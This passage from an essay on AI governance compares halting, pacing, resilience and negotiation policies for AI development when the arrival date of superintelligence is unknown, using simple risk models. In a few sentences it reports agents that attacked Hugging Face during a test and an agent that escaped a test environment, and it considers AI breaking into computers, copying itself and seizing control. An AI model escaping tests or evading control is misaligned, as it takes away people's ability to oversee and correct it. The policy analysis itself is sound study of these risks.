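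Medical progress could also reduce the number of people who die during a halt. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Most people alive could then expect to survive a fifty-year delay, and fewer would die during it than during a ten-year delay today. Someone who rejects long halts mainly because people die while they wait could accept one in that case.

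### A jump at the end

If chips kept improving and piling up during a halt, developers could use all of them as soon as it ended. AI might then advance suddenly, leaving safety researchers little time to study each new model. In the earlier example, 7.5 years' worth of progress still happens during a thirty-year halt. If that progress consisted of chips and methods that nobody could yet use at full scale, much of it might take effect almost at once when the halt ended. Matthew Barnett thinks the prospect of such a jump would make governments reluctant to end the halt.

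AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event interrupted a technology and faster growth followed. The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stalled progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend. AI Impacts found no other case of faster growth after such an interruption.

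One reply to the overhang argument is that a pause would also reduce the resources developers need for a jump. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* lists investment in chips, research, infrastructure and recruitment, all of which would fall. This reply is stronger for MIRI's halt, which restricts research, than for a pause in only the largest training runs. Under the narrower pause, companies would still have good reasons to buy chips and improve their methods. Governments could also raise the compute limit in small steps, as Finke proposes.

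The objections about lost investment and a sudden jump partly conflict. If money and talent leave AI for good, less progress builds up to cause a jump when the halt ends. If they stay, the industry can recover quickly.

### What would justify starting thirty years early

Suppose everyone knew the threshold was thirty years away. If people could learn to build superintelligence safely by then, they would need no halt. If learning this took forty-five years, governments could wait almost thirty years before imposing a halt, which would then have to last about fifteen years instead of forty-five.

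Work on human enhancement could start immediately, regardless of when the halt began. Yudkowsky and Soares say it cannot run alongside AI development, because enhanced researchers could not win a race against companies that might build superintelligence within about six years. If superintelligence were thirty years away, however, governments could fund the biotechnology while ordinary AI progress continued.

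The case for starting now would therefore depend on whether a later halt could still be enforced. With the previous section's values, if a halt removes 80 percentage points of risk, the thirty extra years are worthwhile when waiting has more than a 3% chance of making a later halt impossible. At the higher yearly cost, that threshold is 15%. If a halt removes only 20 points, the thresholds rise to 12% and 60%.

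Those figures assume that the early halt would survive. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting thirty years would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If governments could not restore it after a collapse, starting early would reduce the risk only if waiting had more than a 45% chance of making a later halt impossible. Someone could believe this if they expected AI chips and methods to spread too widely for any later government to control. They would also have to explain why the same spread would not end a halt that began today.

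## Other policies for an unknown date

Someone who accepts that the arrival date is unknown can still reject a halt. Governments could prepare for several dates at once, make society harder to damage, slow AI development without stopping it, or pause it while they negotiate. The main objection to most of these policies suggested by MIRI's premises is that the dangerous threshold may be close and nobody can see it, so any policy that lets AI keep improving may let AI cross it.

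### Dividing effort between early and late dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises people to spread their effort, as well as their probability, over the plausible arrival dates. He recommends giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks most governments do too little about early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little about late arrival.

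If transformative AI comes in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, an investment bubble may have burst and ruined some of those companies. China may have built a strong chip industry in response to American export controls, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters want. A treaty that no government would sign now might be possible then, so Ord wants some people to work on ideas that look unrealistic today. He also worries that people who warn about AI will lose influence if years pass without a transformation. This risk is somewhat smaller for MIRI because it refuses to name a year.

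Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", Ord had to ask what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and any government that wanted to design a halt would need people like them.

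MIRI can reply that slow projects don't help if superintelligence arrives early. If there is a 20% chance that AI crosses the threshold within five years, and a 90% chance of catastrophe when it does, there is an 18% risk of catastrophe that projects taking longer than that cannot reduce. Some of the effort must therefore go into measures that work quickly, and MIRI thinks a halt is the only one. But a halt can be part of a hedge. Ord himself favours a moratorium on superintelligence, alongside work that would help only if AI comes late.

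### Resilience and AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with MIRI more deeply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but stayed under human control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

They expect the large effects of AI to take decades, because after a method is invented, companies still have to build products and people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

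Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for detecting sepsis worked well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whom doctors have overlooked. Narayanan and Kapoor think mistakes like this keep people cautious where errors have serious consequences, and that regulators can respond to new dangers as they arise. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

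Their main policy for catastrophic risks is resilience, which broadly means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. Resilience has an advantage over a halt for a government that doesn't know the date, because secure software and well-prepared hospitals are useful in 2028 and in 2066, even if superintelligence never arrives. Better defences could also raise the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous.

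Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, they expect AI to cause problems similar to those caused by earlier technologies, such as inequality. A ban on new models could add to these problems by protecting the few companies that already own the best ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment. MIRI thinks a sufficiently capable AI could break into computers and copy itself before anyone adopted it. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, is some evidence for MIRI's view, but it does not show that AI could escape human control permanently.

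Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could be 90% confident in their view and give MIRI's the other 10%. If a halt would remove 80 points of risk in MIRI's world and none in theirs, it removes 8 points on average. Starting a halt five years earlier is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival, assuming MIRI is right about the danger, is above 5% at the lower of the earlier costs or 25% at the higher. The harm a halt would do in a normal world therefore matters a great deal, but being fairly sure that AI is normal isn't enough to rule out a halt.

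### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. It calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but does not call for the slowdown itself.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take control of computers across the whole internet. Under his proposal, training would continue while companies admitted outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries agreed on common standards and limits, and democratic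 governments tried to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's best argument is that a slowdown is most useful once models are capable enough for alignment researchers to learn from them. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes even an extra year or two of that research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. A short delay at the right time might then achieve more than a long one that began too early, and sick people would not have to wait decades for new treatments.

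Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals at the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

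On the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. It argued that competition has benefits but that people must stay in control. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment.

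OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

A lower score means better prediction. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their scores. If two models have the same sum of 910 for a passage, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their scores are 0.70 and 0.50. Companies could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

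Choosing the limit is harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. That test is more meaningful than log-perplexity alone, provided people notice in time when monitoring stops working.

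### How much time pacing would gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much Amodei's measures would slow AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calculated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures rest on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 14-day period would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would add only two or three days of delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All the figures are medians of wide ranges.

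The delays on offer in December are much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. However, he presents the 14 days as a first step, and a government agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes an objection close to the one that MIRI's premises imply. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines a driver who is going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, has no idea where the edge is, and decides to slow to 50. He thinks the driver must stop, and that slowing to 85 km/h would more fairly represent what Anthropic has offered.

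The picture can also be used to argue for slowing down instead of stopping. A driver who slows from 90 to 50 km/h gains 32 seconds if the edge is one kilometre away and 21 minutes if it is forty. Slowing down is reasonable if the fog is likely to lift in the extra time. For AI, this would mean that researchers solved alignment, or at least learned to recognise the danger, before AI crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei has to believe that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

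### Pausing first, then negotiating

The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Lifland says this would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate a long slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the United States tried to slow China down.

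Lifland expects that it will take many years of slowdown, even with AI's help, before people know with high confidence how to align superintelligence. America's lead over China is far shorter, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would be enough, but Amodei does not say so, and one of Amodei's three steps is coordination with China.

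This plan is close to MIRI's until the negotiations fail. MIRI thinks superintelligence would be just as deadly whoever built it, so building it before China would not help. The AI Futures Project's fallback makes sense if a careful American project would have a meaningfully better chance of building it safely than a Chinese one. That depends on how hard alignment is and whether the two governments would take equal care.

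Supporters of a halt disagree about how much to prepare in case they fail to get one. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would work hardest for a global pause that lasted decades. If that failed, he would want the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their lead allowed, perhaps two or six months, and use the time for alignment research with the most advanced AIs. He calls this dangerous but sees no better option when nobody can stop the race (Alexander 2026, *Against SURA*). He opposes telling companies to stop alone with no plan for what happens if others continue.

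Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that a company could pause alone more sensibly than this. It could move its staff to alignment work and products, invite others to join, and resume training if nobody did. He thinks pausing this way may be easier than promising to pause if rivals do, because such a promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

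MIRI thinks a pause of a few months would be far too short. Alexander's fallback also requires companies to recognise when they are just short of superintelligence, which MIRI doubts they can do.

### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats all these policies as ways to give safety research enough time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) writes that safe development requires progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to restrain AI when necessary for safety. Even if AIs do most of the alignment research, they need time to do it.

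He thinks opponents of restraint often fail to face this. If they admit that humanity can survive some realistic cases only by slowing AI down, their plan for those cases is "to die". This is a good objection to relying on resilience alone, but it doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor if they deny that such cases are realistic.

Carlsmith finds the case for "building the brakes" quite strong. He means gaining the option to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it, much like MIRI's off switch. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would already be restraining AI a good deal. But he has doubts about restraint in practice, especially between countries. He worries most that an international regime would concentrate power or let authoritarian states gain ground.

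Carlsmith distinguishes between red-lighting, which stops progress, and green-lighting, which allows more progress once someone has shown that it is safe. A red light is easier to design. To approve a new model, an international body might have to see companies' secret methods, and sharing those among the member countries could be hard to accept and could centralise AI development. MIRI's treaty is mostly a red light. Governments could leave the rest for later if the red light held for decades, but he points out that they would need the rest soon if it did not.

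### The policies at three arrival dates

The table compares what each policy would do if AI would otherwise cross the dangerous threshold in one, ten or forty years. Supporters of these policies mostly discuss the near future, so many entries are inferences from how the policies work.

| Policy | 1 year | 10 years | 40 years | Assumption about alignment | Assumption about cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
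| Hedging | Only fast measures help | Many slow projects pay off | Nearly all have time to pay off | None in particular | Varies by project |
| Resilience | Little time to improve defences | Defences can improve a lot | Institutions can adapt fully | People can keep control without a breakthrough | Mostly national action is enough |
| Pacing | Gains weeks or months, or a year or two if much stricter | Could wait until models are more dangerous | Little reason to start | A little more time helps greatly | Companies cooperate, and later China if possible |
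| Pause, then negotiate | Stops American work just in time | Gains years if a deal follows | Could start much later | Needs many years | China agrees, or the US stays ahead |
| Building the brakes | Probably not ready | Ready if work starts soon | Plenty of time to test them | Uncertain, so keep the option to stop | Governments can agree when evidence is stronger |
| MIRI's halt | Prevents the crossing if it holds | Prevents it if it holds | May start decades too early | Very hard, perhaps the work of generations | Nearly all countries comply, perhaps for decades |

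A halt looks best in the first column, where most of the other policies have too little time to work. But a worldwide treaty would also be very hard to arrange within a year. If the threshold is that close, inspectors and laws may come too late, and the only option fast enough may be for a few governments to order their own companies to stop.

### When MIRI's objection succeeds

MIRI's objection to partial measures assumes both that the threshold is unknown and that researchers are unlikely to solve alignment before AI reaches it. A simple model can separate the second assumption from the date when superintelligence arrives.

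Let T be the number of years until AI crosses the threshold without any slowdown, and u the chance in each year that researchers solve alignment, if they have not done so already. The chance that they fail to solve it in time is

(1 − u)ᵀ

If pacing adds x years, the chance of failure becomes

(1 − u)ᵀ × (1 − u)ˣ

A halt would add M years, but governments have only a probability b of agreeing to one and making it work. If they fail, they gain no time at all. The chance of failure is then

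(1 − u)ᵀ × [1 − b + b × (1 − u)ᴹ]

A halt therefore does better than pacing when

(1 − u)ˣ > 1 − b + b × (1 − u)ᴹ

T appears on both sides and cancels out. In this model, the arrival date affects how much difference the choice makes but not which policy is better.

The next table shows the chance of solving alignment in time if pacing adds two years, the most that Amodei mentions, and if a halt would add thirty years but has only a 50% chance of happening and working.

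| Yearly chance of solving alignment | Years to the threshold | No slowdown | Pacing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| 2% | 10 | 18% | 22% | 37% |
| 2% | 40 | 55% | 57% | 66% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 88% | 75% |
| 50% | 10 or 40 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With these values, trying for a halt is better than pacing only if the yearly chance of solving alignment is below about 29%. If a halt has only a 10% chance of happening and working, that threshold falls to about 3%. If a halt has a 5% chance, pacing is better whatever the yearly chance of solving alignment. These comparisons assume that pacing adds two full years. If it adds only the two months that Lifland estimates for the longer waiting period, trying for a halt with a 50% chance of happening and working is better unless the yearly chance of solving alignment is above 98%.

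The model treats the policies as mutually exclusive, although governments could pace development while negotiating a halt. It also leaves out the benefits people would miss during thirty years without better AI, and including them would favour pacing. Still, MIRI's objection clearly succeeds if alignment is very hard and a halt is feasible, but it can fail otherwise.

Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, has been pessimistic about alignment for years. Kraus recounts that in an April 2022 post, ostensibly a joke, Yudkowsky called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Amodei says today's models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well. Lifland's view is between theirs, since he expects people to need many years to solve alignment. None of the three has a reliable way to estimate u, and successes with present models may not carry over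 to a superintelligence.

Amodei, Lifland and MIRI disagree much less about timing than about policy, so different dates cannot be the main reason their policies differ. Amodei fears very dangerous agents within 6 to 12 months, Lifland and his colleagues think AI may automate its own research in 2027, and MIRI has long said that it cannot rule out superintelligence within a year or two. But Amodei rejects a pause, Lifland wants one with a fallback, and MIRI wants a halt that may last decades.

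The dispute over cooperation also depends little on when superintelligence will arrive. Amodei considers a pause infeasible, while Lifland wants to try for one and find out whether it is. In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. This shows that the two governments can agree on something about AI, but a hotline doesn't require either of them to give anything up.

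### Where dates decide

Dates matter more if the yearly chance of solving alignment changes as AI improves. Amodei thinks research on weak models taught people little. If he is right and the threshold is forty years away, a halt today might freeze AI at a level too weak for researchers to learn what they need. The years just before the threshold would then be far more valuable than the present ones, so the model would be wrong to treat u as constant, and T would no longer cancel out. MIRI's plan to enhance human intelligence is a partial answer because it does not require better AI, but it would not require a halt either if the threshold were that far away.

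The AI Futures Project's urgency depends on how close the threshold is, because a closer threshold leaves more of the necessary alignment research to be done during a pause. Lifland's call to stop as soon as possible makes sense because he thinks the danger is close.

The date also determines whether governments can build Carlsmith's brakes or MIRI's off switch in time. For individuals, it affects which projects are worth starting. Under Ord's forecast, his book keeps 80% of its value, but someone who sees an 80% chance of transformative AI within five years should expect it to keep only 20%. For them, the book would have to be four times as valuable to be equally worth writing.
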